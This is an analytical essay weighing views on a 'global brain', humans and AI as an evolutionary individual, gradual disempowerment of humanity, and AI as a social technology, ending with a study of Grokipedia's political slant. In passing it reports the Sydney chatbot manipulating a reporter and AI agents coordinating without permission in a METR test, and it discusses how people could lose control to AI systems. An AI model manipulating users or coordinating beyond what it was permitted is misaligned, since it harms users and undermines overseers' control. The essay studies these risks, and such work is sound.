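Schneider does not claim that a global brain would be conscious, or that the whole internet would become one. Asking whether the network as a whole would have goals and act on them is therefore a fairer test of her view than asking for evidence of feelings.

Two-way feedback cannot show that people and networked AI form a mind. A miller's purchase raises the price of wheat, and the new price affects what he buys next week. This makes him a dynamical node in the wheat market, but the market does not want anything. Schneider herself gives an economy as an example of a complex adaptive system.

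Schneider's other conditions aren't enough to show that a network is a mind either. A search engine's index draws on a huge amount of internet content without being a brain. Humanlike abilities would be better evidence, but the network as a whole would have to have them. Each person in a football crowd of 50,000 has a memory, but that doesn't give the crowd a memory of its own. To show that a network remembers, one would have to show that information stored by one service guides the others in something like the way a person's memories guide her actions. Google's shared databases do a little of this. Schneider doesn't discuss how to measure integration, for lack of space, but in a footnote she suggests integrated information theory, which tries to measure how far a system works as a unit.

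The last part of her definition is the most problematic, because it includes systems that have no goals of their own, so long as an organisation controls them. Google, its services and its users might come close to qualifying today. In that case, "people become part of a global brain" means roughly that a huge company and its customers influence each other, which is true and important. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is alarming mainly if one takes "global brain" to mean "autonomous global brain", which the premises don't guarantee.

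Schneider admits she cannot tell whether a global brain exists yet, since it could have hidden capacities and governments keep some of their systems secret. She finished the paper in January 2025 and expected the premise to hold within five to ten years, so by about 2035 at the latest, if current trends continued. The trends she describes are good evidence that companies will integrate their services further, but much weaker evidence that the result will have its own goals. If a global brain could exist undetected, nobody will be able to show in 2035 that the forecast was wrong.

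One sign that a system has a goal is that it reaches the same result another way when the first way is blocked. Suppose a regulator bans video platforms from recommending enraging clips, and people then spend less time online. If that time recovers because search results, notifications and several companies' chatbots have all become more enraging, though no employee decided they should, that would be some evidence that the network as a whole has a goal. It would not be conclusive, because each company's software might be optimizing for attention separately.

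Schneider's own evidence for emergent behaviour includes a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI ran with two teams of AI agents, in which the agents stockpiled objects to gain an advantage. OpenAI called this emergent tool use, which seems right, but the agents were finding surprising ways to pursue a goal the researchers had set. She also cites Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage in 2023. Sydney was one erratic system, and its developers were able to change it. Her remaining evidence is that language models gain unexpected abilities as they grow, though she concedes that poor measurement of the earlier models may partly explain this.

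METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a large number of AI agents had coordinated without permission during a test. This makes Schneider's worry about interacting machines much more credible. But the coordinating agents were all software, so the finding is not evidence that people who use AI services become parts of a group with goals of its own.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

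Biologists have a better account of how a whole can come to act for its own sake. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes merged into complex cells, and cells formed bodies. Natural selection then favoured bodies that worked well as bodies. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry observed that parts able to reproduce independently before one of these major transitions can afterwards do so only as parts of the larger unit. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) quotes this observation, which is a useful test for such a transition.

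Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that growing dependence between humans and AI could lead to another evolutionary transition, with selection acting on the two together. Bownds (2025), in a blog post with the same title, takes them to mean that competition between cultures could become competition between hybrids of culture and AI.

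For this to happen, the human–AI combinations would have to differ from each other, reproduce, and pass on their differences, some of which would have to affect how many successors a combination leaves. It is not obvious how two unrelated things could start to do this together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that outside circumstances can do it for them at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

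Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell showed how in an experiment for that paper. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two kinds of bacteria, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they picked the 30 yellowest wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used them to start 60 new wells. In a second set, they picked the 30 wells at random. After 35 rounds, the green bacteria, which grow slightly faster, had taken over every well in the random set, but the mixtures had survived in the set chosen for colour. The two kinds of bacteria had no tie to each other at the start, but the experimenters' rule made selection act on the pair.

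Rainey imagines a similar rule for people. A law could require everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents onto a new device for each child. Children would inherit both their parents' genes and software that had adapted to their parents over years of use. Pairs of person and device would vary and reproduce, so selection could act on them. He points out that parents already pass on phones with their apps and subscriptions, and he worries about what a state or a religious group might do with such a law.

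The experiment shows that an outside rule can hold two kinds of organism together, but not that they come to need each other or would stay together without the rule. For those claims, Rainey relies on mathematical models in which the partners evolve ways of keeping their numbers in balance. In the human case, somebody has to write and enforce the law, so people would be in charge of the arrangement for as long as it needed that law.

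Today's language models do not meet the conditions, as Rainey himself says in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, but the models do not leave offspring in the ordinary Darwinian sense. They can change which people prosper without forming a reproducing unit with them. He sees more potential in AI that passes from parent to child, and in AI that copies itself, evolves and then forms partnerships with people. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt comments that it remains unclear how people and self-copying AI could become subject to such a process.

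The evolutionary argument supports Schneider's view less than one might expect, because selection needs a population, and a single planet-wide brain would have neither rivals nor offspring. Rainey says similarly that one society may replace another, as grey squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but that societies do not produce daughter societies the way beehives produce daughter hives. Schneider agrees that a global brain would not evolve in a Darwinian way, and expects market forces, computing costs and regulation to shape it instead. The evolutionary argument therefore points to many small combinations of people and AI, not to the one or few enormous ones that Schneider's does.

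Rainey's 2026 paper considers businesses the most plausible candidates. Suppose a lettings agency keeps its routines, training materials and decision rules in one AI system. To open in another town, the owner copies the system and hires local staff, and the new branch resembles the old one because the software is the same. If each branch running version A of the system opens three more every year, and each branch running version B opens only one, then after three years a single A branch has become 64 and a single B branch has become 8. Version A comes to dominate whether or not it is better for tenants. Rainey expects firms like this to select, train and keep employees who go along with the system's decisions.

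This could begin with existing technology, though it may be less new than it looks. Fast-food chains have used printed manuals to copy their routines from town to town for decades, and nobody considers these chains a new form of life. AI would make the copies more exact and let them adjust to local conditions. This might make selection between firms much stronger, but the effect has not been measured.

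Even if humans and AI became a single evolutionary individual, that individual would not necessarily have a mind. An oak tree is an evolutionary individual but does not think. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) accepts Rainey and Hochberg's framework and asks what further organisation would make a human–AI composite a cognitive individual too.

People also might not control the new individual. Rainey thinks they could end up like mitochondria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus, which descends from the other partner in the merger. He argues that selection does not depend on where the parts came from, so having invented AI would give people no special protection.

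### Tight coupling and weak control

The evidence for close ties between people and AI is better for single pairs than for whole societies. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Hochberg co-wrote, compares human–AI pairs by how capable the AI is, how rich and lasting the exchange is, and how much control the person keeps. A robot vacuum cleaner is an instrument that its owner switches on and off, while a language model can be a collaborator with a wide range of behaviour. In an integrated pair, perception and decision-making are spread across the person and the AI.

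The placements are judgements rather than measurements. In the text, one of the scheme's three dimensions is human control, but in the diagram's caption it is the person's cognitive complexity.

The most useful part of the scheme covers cases where the exchange is close but the person's control is weak. Solé and colleagues call this a "humanbot", a term from *Rise of the humanbot* (Solé, 2017), which suggested that long-shared memories might blur the line between a person and a robot that can learn and talk. Consider a man who tells a chatbot every night that his colleagues are plotting against him. If each conversation leaves his suspicion at 80% of its previous strength, ten conversations reduce it to about a tenth, but at 120% they make it about six times as strong. The numbers are invented, but small differences in how a chatbot responds can compound in this way over a long relationship.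 Solé and colleagues stress that the person need not be unintelligent, since loneliness or strong attachment to the chatbot can also weaken control.

This makes it doubtful that closer connections lead to a greater mind. A closely connected person and AI can also think worse together than the person did alone. But the evidence is thin. For cases of delusion, Solé and colleagues rely on press reports about individual users, which cannot show how common the problem is.

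They also explain why they consider today's AI systems low in agency. They define a viability function, *V*, which measures how far a system is from breaking down, and a policy, *π*, which is the system's rule for choosing actions. *J(π)* is the total viability that the system can expect over some period if it follows that policy. Agency is then the size of the change in *J* when the policy changes:

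*A* = |∂*J*/∂*π*|

A bacterium that swims away from food dies, so its actions matter a great deal to its survival and its agency is high. A chatbot can give bad answers all day and keep running, and engineers can copy it or restore it from a backup. Bad decisions can bankrupt the company that sells the chatbot, so by this measure the company probably has more agency than the chatbot.

Low agency in this sense is only partly reassuring. Schneider uses "agency" for systems that act without continuous human oversight, and a system could do that without any stake in its own survival. Machines can also influence a living group without wanting anything. Solé and colleagues describe experiments in which Halloy and co-workers placed small robots among insects. The robots imitated the insects' chemical signals and movements well enough for the insects to treat them as members of the group, and a minority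 of robots could change the whole group's decision. In the terms used earlier, the robots had weight in the group's conclusions, while the researchers who programmed them supplied the direction.

Solé and colleagues do not expect close coupling between people and AI to produce a stable higher-level individual automatically. Past transitions of this kind needed ways to align the parts' interests and suppress conflict between them. Without these, people might come to depend on AI and lose autonomy, but not become part of a functioning whole.

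### People are not cells

An obvious objection to both arguments is that people, unlike liver cells, can leave. They can close an account, change jobs and have children without any software being involved. Rainey grants in his 2023 paper that people would not fully depend on their devices at first, although the devices would depend on people from the start. He replies that selection produces dependence over time. The ancestor of the mitochondrion, for example, lived on its own before it came to depend on its host cell.

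He is right that independence today does not rule out a transition later, but he ignores how slowly people reproduce. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days. Thirty-five human generations, at 25 to 30 years each, would take roughly 900 to 1,000 years, and some government would have to enforce the inheritance law for much of that time. Culture can make people dependent far sooner, but not through selection acting on human–AI pairs. For the next century or so, people's ability to reproduce without AI is a strong reason to doubt that they will become like cells.

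Employees have less protection from a firm that spreads by copying its AI system. Such a firm does not need them to have children, because it can hire other people's grown children. By Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's test, no transition has taken place, since the employees still reproduce independently. They can also quit, though an agent who leaves one lettings agency may find that the next uses a copy of the same system.

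## The view that people lose control without any machine seeking it

When a lettings agency replaces half its staff with software, the software isn't trying to take their jobs, and the owner only wants a smaller wage bill. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control over society through many small decisions like this to replace people with AI, without a takeover. They call this gradual disempowerment. Their argument doesn't depend on a global brain or a new evolutionary individual, and it could hold even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

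### The argument in seven steps

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting, shopping and striking, and also without trying, because institutions have needed people's work, attention and consent.
3. AI becomes able to supply most of what institutions needed people for.
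4. Competition rewards those who replace people, so even reluctant firms and governments do it.
5. Institutions that no longer need people drift away from what people want, and people have less power to pull them back.
6. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a loss in one leads to losses in the others.
7. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they cannot recover the ability.

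Kulveit and colleagues think that the influence people have without trying matters more than votes and strikes, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. A café sells decent coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, the customers no longer have wages to spend, and the café's landlord may earn more from a tenant who serves other companies' machines.

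States have depended on people in similar ways. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers has to consider which orders they would refuse. Rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, have less need to listen to their citizens. The same might become true of a state that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used machines as guards.

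Competition pushes organizations to replace people. A firm whose managers check every decision will be slower than one whose managers don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same pressure on armies, since a force without AI would lose to a force with it. It adds that people lose the skills they would need to take command again. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this loss of skills can begin before the machines can do the work well. A student who expects software to translate contracts in five years has little reason to spend those years learning to do it, so an employer who then needs a human translator won't find one.

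Government action may not restore the influence people lose in the economy. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income to replace lost wages, citizens depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on their work. People's influence over the economy then depends on their influence over the state, and that influence is weakening for separate reasons. Harm can also spread directly from one system to another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both public policy and public attitudes.

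The loss of control might be hard to notice, because people could get richer while it happened. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000, while the part that serves people grows from 70 to 140. People have twice as much, but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. In either case, as AI systems do more of the work, people lose control, and the loss then becomes irreversible.

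### How culture could stop depending on people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They describe culture as evolving: ideas compete, and those that people remember and pass on survive. A bread recipe spreads because it feeds the people who use it. Harmful ideas spread too, but only up to a point, because an idea that ruins its followers loses the people who would pass it on. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, have dwindled from thousands of members to a handful.

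This limit holds only while ideas need people to pass them on, and AI could take over every role people play in that. As an author, AI costs little to use and can adapt a story to each reader. It also influences what people write by suggesting phrases. As an audience, it reads on people's behalf, so writers start to write for it, much as video makers already cater to the quirks of recommendation software. As a go-between, it chooses and explains what people see. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that parts of culture might eventually become inaccessible without AI, as the legal system mostly is without a lawyer.

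The companion may be the most influential of these roles. AI companies can offer something like unlimited patience at any hour, which few people get from their friends. A bad idea from a friend usually reaches other friends who may object, while one from a companion can stay in a private conversation for months.

A small model shows how this could change which ideas survive. Suppose that one copy of an idea turns into *g* copies after a week, where

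*g* = (1 − *m*)*h* + *ma*

Here *m* is the share of the sharing done by machines, *h* is the growth an idea would have if only people passed it on, and *a* is its growth if only machines did. A useful idea might have *h* = 1.3 and *a* = 1.0, while a useless one that suits machines, perhaps because it is easy to summarise, might have *h* = 0.9 and *a* = 1.4.

| Copies after ten weeks, starting from one | Machines do 20% of the passing-on | Machines do 80% |
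|---|---|---|
| Useful idea | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| Useless idea that suits machines | 1.0 | 13.8 |

The useless idea overtakes the useful one once machines handle more than half of the transmission, even though people's tastes have not changed and no machine in the model wants anything. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on machines and people favouring different ideas. Companies train chatbots partly on what users approve of, which pulls machines' preferences (*a*) towards people's (*h*). If the two were equal, machines could handle all of the transmission without changing which ideas won.

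The best evidence that *a* and *h* can differ is Sydney, the erratic Bing chatbot that Schneider also cites. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Kulveit and colleagues take this as an early case of a cultural pattern that survives because machines reproduce it easily. But human selection also played a part, since people first spread the outbursts because they found them funny or alarming, and companies now adjust their models to suppress such behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small.

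AI could also speed up cultural change without altering which ideas people prefer. People took years to learn to distrust spam emails and to recognise social media addiction. Software that tests thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory might find a new one that works before anyone has learned to resist the previous one. Human culture would not necessarily decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to the present position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

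### A news story with nobody to correct it

Suppose a hospital announces in a press release that it will close its maternity ward at night and that the next ward is 20 minutes away by car. That is true by day, but the road crosses a bridge that closes to traffic at 11 p.m., and the detour takes 55 minutes.

The local paper's AI system turns the release into an article. A reporter from the town would have known about the bridge, but the paper no longer employs one. An editor still approves the article, along with 60 others that day. Human correction first weakens here, and it can weaken a great deal without formally disappearing. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that staff had allegedly produced using generative AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that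 seven people took part in a four-stage approval process and that some signed off without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

A news feed then ranks the article by how many people are likely to click on it. Readers still influence the ranking, but someone who clicks to complain counts the same as someone who believes the article. An AI summary shortens the article to two sentences and omits "according to the hospital".

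Finally, a pregnant woman asks a chatbot how far she would have to travel at night, and it answers 20 minutes. Readers can no longer correct the figure. She never sees the article, so she cannot write to the paper about it. The answer appears only on her phone, so her neighbour, who drives that road every night, doesn't see it.

The following month, the paper's AI system searches for background on the hospital, finds the 20-minute figure in four places and prints it again. The hospital's board asks for an AI summary of public reaction and learns that nobody has objected. Readers who now get their news from chatbots cancel their subscriptions, so the paper cannot afford to hire the reporter back.

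Experience still corrects some errors, since sooner or later a couple will reach the bridge at midnight. Courts can also help. Chin and colleagues cite a recent German ruling about Google's AI Overviews that makes a company liable for harm from its AI's statements if those statements do not appear directly in the sources. In the hospital case, however, the false figure came from a source, so the ruling might not apply.

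Nothing corrects people's values the way an obstacle on the road corrects a mistaken belief about the route. If ten years of coverage compare hospitals by cost per birth, readers may come to think that low cost makes a hospital good.

### Control as the ability to change one's goals

Chin and colleagues define control, which is what people would lose, as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. This excludes anything that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. To be in control, a person or group must be able to set and reset goals, and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. It also needs what Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to handle the range of situations it faces, and its parts must not work against its aims.

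Humanity as a whole has control when it can set and reset the goals that determine its future. Chin and colleagues give the ozone layer as an example of success. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is gradually recovering.

Of the four senses of dominance, this definition is closest to direction. It also involves irreversibility, because it includes the ability to reset goals. Share of the work matters much less to it. A society that chose its goals freely in 2026 but could not change them in 2046 would have lost control, even if it still got everything it had asked for.

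But people can lose control in this sense without AI dominating anything. If a court receives so much fake evidence that it can no longer judge cases, it has lost control, even though no machine has gained it.

The definition is also easier to apply to a town than to humanity. A town has a council and a plan, and one can check whether the council can change the plan. Humanity has no central authority, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that its goals emerge from billions of people who argue with, persuade and imitate each other. They argue that AI now mediates these exchanges and filters which ideas reach people. If so, a loss of control would be hard to detect, because there is no record of what humanity would otherwise have wanted.

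### Loyal assistants, property and time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI could concentrate power in a few hands without a coup, but finds little reason to think that everybody would lose it. If engineers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful, extremely capable assistants to warn them of a coming disaster. It is hard to see why they would then compete so fiercely, or let culture drift so far, that they lost their own power. If this is right, the likely result is rule by a small number of people, which would be bad for everyone else but would not be dominance by AI.

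Everyone else might have loyal assistants too. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has recommended AI representatives for individuals, and Kulveit and colleagues include them among their proposed remedies. A tenant who has never been able to afford a lawyer could have something like one at any hour, and would be better represented than before.

*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, whose author co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and better ones, because they can pay for more computing power. At present, a person who sues a large company faces other people, whom she can sometimes outwit. A cheap AI system might have little chance against an expensive one. The company's systems could also work closely together, while a million customers' systems would each have different instructions.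 The author expects representatives to help, but thinks people also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

Nobody knows how much the difference in computing power would matter. The co-author's research group began to study bargaining between AI systems, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. One commenter on the post argues that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. Another proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI system and have them all debate in a huge parliament. This would remove the inequality, but the second commenter thinks it would work only if the government banned stronger private systems.

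The co-author's other reply is stronger, though the post only sketches it. A perfectly loyal assistant serves its user's wishes, and many of those wishes come from culture. If machine-written culture has convinced a user that people should leave decisions to machines, her assistant will argue for that on her behalf.

A different objection is that people own the AI companies, directly or through their pensions. In another comment beneath the post, someone asks why companies would do things that are catastrophic for their shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also need a state to enforce their rights, so the protection people get from ownership again depends on keeping their influence over the state.

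Laws may keep people formally in power after they have lost real control. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he does not decide how the government spends them. This comparison only partly supports Kulveit and colleagues, because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, to opponents who wanted it, rather than through inattention.

Gradual change also seems likely to leave people time to respond, as the payments company Klarna did. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Klarna sharply slowed its hiring, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Chin and colleagues regard some loss of control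 as normal and care more about whether people can recover from it. They suggest that organisations give AI systems more responsibility in small steps, as they would with an employee, and reduce that responsibility if the systems do worse than the people they replaced.

Klarna changed course because its service had become worse, which shows that competition can hurt a firm that replaces people too early. The company would have had no commercial reason to reverse if the assistant had been better than the staff at everything, as Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to be. Klarna could also still find trained people to hire, and its customers had money to spend elsewhere. Both would become less likely as the argument's earlier steps came true. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may see the problem and still fail to coordinate, because companies that profit from the change can use their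 money to influence government and public opinion.

### The weakest step

The weakest part of the argument is its claim that institutions gradually stop serving people they no longer need. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, whose work few employers need, partly because pensioners vote. People can evidently keep some influence over institutions through laws, habits and affection, even after those institutions need them less.

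Kulveit and colleagues could answer that most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and that pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves. Neither case, nor any other in history, shows what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed. The claim is plausible but largely untested. It is more convincing for culture than for the state, because a constitution can give people the vote whether or not anyone needs their labour but cannot keep ideas from spreading without people.

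Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of widely consumed content that people create. These would mostly track how much of the work AI does. To test the weakest step, researchers would need to find institutions that have already replaced most of their staff and check whether those institutions still change course when the public objects.

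## The view that AI is a social technology and power stays with people

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require machines with aims of their own. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that today's models have none. They think the debate about AI systems as intelligent agents is mistaken, and they compare large language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, any power that comes from AI belongs to people, and the question is which people hold it.

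### Libraries, markets and language models

A cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. Shalizi (2025) gives writing, printing and sound recording as examples, and describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during its training.

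Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, turn a mass of detail into a short summary that strangers can act on. These summaries are lossy: nobody can recover the detail from them. A miller who sees the price of wheat rise by £10 a tonne can't tell whether blight or a rival's large order caused the rise. Farrell and colleagues regard language models as lossy summaries of human writing. People can also rework these summaries, for example by asking a model for a contract in plain English.

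Farrell and colleagues define an intelligent agent as something that perceives a changing world and acts on it, revises its picture of that world, and comes up with new goals. In their view, people do this, and cultural and social technologies pass on and organise the results. As evidence that current models aren't agents, they cite chatbots' invented facts, which they trace to the models having no conception of truth and falsity. This is weak evidence, since a dog that barks at its reflection is mistaken but still an agent. Their better argument is that a model's abilities come from people's writing and judgements. They don't expect larger versions of the same design to become agents, though they grant that some future system could.

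In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi place AI in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. They make no forecast about the pace of change, and they think the outcome depends on who manages to organise. Editors, peer review and libel law tempered the effects of print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators did the same for markets, but only because people fought for these safeguards over a long time.

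### A city of people and agents

Evans, another of the four, has since co-written a paper that makes AI sound much less like a library. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect machine intelligence to grow like a city rather than into a single giant mind. Eight billion people would interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They think this has already begun.

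They argue mainly from history. Language, writing and bureaucracy made people more capable by connecting them, and a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They also cite their own research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often read like a debate between several points of view, and amplifying the debate improved the answers. Developers had not asked for the debate, which emerged when they rewarded models only for being correct. This is good evidence that a single model can benefit from internal argument, but weaker evidence about agents that work for rival firms and have different tasks.

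Evans and colleagues also write that most of the minds in this society will be non-biological, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are like library catalogues. An agent with a difficult task can already make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. To restrain such agents, Evans and colleagues want institutions in which power checks power. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software, and a court's AI might examine the government's risk assessments.

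They insist that people stay in the loop but don't explain what would keep them there. They argue that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. If only the role matters, nothing in the design requires the judge to be a person. Two trillion agents would mean 250 for every person, so people would need rules that protected their roles.

### Slow change

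In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk from his joint project with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built with it and from the spread of those products through society. For example, language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, and people who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. Wider changes in how people live and work come later. A model's test scores therefore don't show whether a product is useful or how soon it will change a profession. Before a town can rely on new planning software, someone has to sell the town a working version, lawyers have to settle who pays for mistakes, and engineers have to learn when to distrust the software.

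Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. A paper they co-wrote, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind. Suppose two agents each get 90 out of 100 train bookings right. One fails only on the ten journeys that cross a border, while the other fails at random. A supervisor can catch all of the first agent's mistakes by checking the ten cross-border bookings, but has to check all 100 to catch the second agent's.

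Slow change gives people time to notice problems, but it doesn't mean they will still be in charge at the end. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions even of Tim Cook, Apple's longtime chief executive. When engines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, and the post asks what they would move to after that. If software made most of a chief executive's decisions while he kept his title, the result would be new even if the technology had spread at a normal pace.

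### Agents that need no reader

AI agents seriously weaken the comparison with print, because a printed book does nothing until somebody reads it. By 2026, agents that worked for hours on their own were common, and they could place orders, change files and send messages to other agents. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even the newest models regularly began from a dialogue with a human user, but that no longer describes agents like those METR found coordinating without permission.

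Such systems partly meet Farrell and colleagues' definition of an agent. They observe a website or a set of files, act on it, and try another way when a step fails. It is less clear that they form new goals, since a person or company usually supplies the task. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also cites research in which models become a "hot mess" as they reason for longer, a problem that larger models don't readily solve. That makes it less likely that a machine would patiently pursue a secret aim for years, but an erratic agent with access to a bank account could still do harm.

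*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) argues that much of what people call agentic AI only appears to pursue goals. This may be right, but whether a system really pursues goals matters little for its influence. If a program that only imitates a buyer orders 5,000 tonnes of wheat, the price rises as it would if a real buyer had placed the order.

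Newer training methods also weaken the comparison with a library. Reasoning models developed their internal debates through being rewarded for correct answers, so at least part of their skill comes from practice rather than from summarising what people wrote.

The comparison with markets and bureaucracies holds up better than the one with books. Unlike a book, which needs a reader, an exchange matches orders all day on its own, and a tax office can send a demand that no official individually decided to send. AI agents fit this description quite well, since they can do clerical work without tiring. But the comparison is also less reassuring, because people find it much harder to ignore a tax office than a book.

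### An encyclopedia with one owner

If AI has no aims, any domination has to come from people, most obviously the owners of the systems. They choose the training data and the sources behind answers that millions of people read. Farrell and colleagues add an economic concern. Distributors of information want to get it cheaply from producers, and centralised ownership of the models strengthens the distributors. Schneider's "leashed" global brain would be an extreme case of this centralised control.

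An owner can also profit from what a summary leaves out. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade allowed 2% dirt. The owner of a grain elevator, a large storage building, could buy one load with 1% dirt at the top price and an equal load with 3% at a lower price, then mix them and sell it all as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

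The best-documented AI case is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025. Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda". A language model, Grok, generates Grokipedia's articles, whereas Wells's encyclopaedia was to have human editors. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Grok was also submitting more than three-quarters of the suggestions and accepting about two-thirds of its own. By comparison, almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year.

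Grokipedia still draws heavily on those people's work. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found that the articles it published under the same kind of open licence as Wikipedia's were on average 90% similar to the Wikipedia versions. Grokipedia as a whole cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them were reliable. It cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, while English Wikipedia didn't cite it at all. The journalist Charlie Savage found invented articles and events in his own entry, and explains in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (2026) that anyone who wants to correct such errors has to persuade the AI.

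The slant of the articles is a good test of whether the owner is steering. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians in both encyclopedias. They used a program that estimates, sentence by sentence, whether the author seems to support conservatives or liberals. For the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, they also had a score, *s*, which runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal voting record to 1 for the most conservative. On average, Grokipedia's text was further to the right than Wikipedia's by

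shift = 0.067 + 0.227*s*

Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia makes most Republicans sound more conservative, hardly changes the average Democrat, and makes the most liberal politicians sound more liberal. A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, a liberal at −0.3 hardly moves, and one at −0.6 moves about 0.07 to the left. Some of this effect may not be bias, because the program can't distinguish a writer who takes sides from one who describes a politician's positions at greater length. Wikipedia also isn't a neutral baseline. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites earlier research that found mostly left-leaning framings in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly further right.

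Koch and Posztos then looked for signs that Grokipedia helps Musk's allies. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172. For 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money, the figure was 0.156. The difference is small enough to be chance, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest bias towards Musk's allies. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. If so, readers get a more polarised picture of politics, the opposite of what Wells had hoped for, and perhaps nobody at xAI decided to give it to them.

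This complicates the claim that owners would be the ones who dominate. Musk chose to build an encyclopedia without human editors, and Columbia Journalism Review cites a New York Times analysis that found he had manipulated individual Grok responses. But an owner's system can also influence readers in ways the owner didn't choose, as the planning software did in the invented town.

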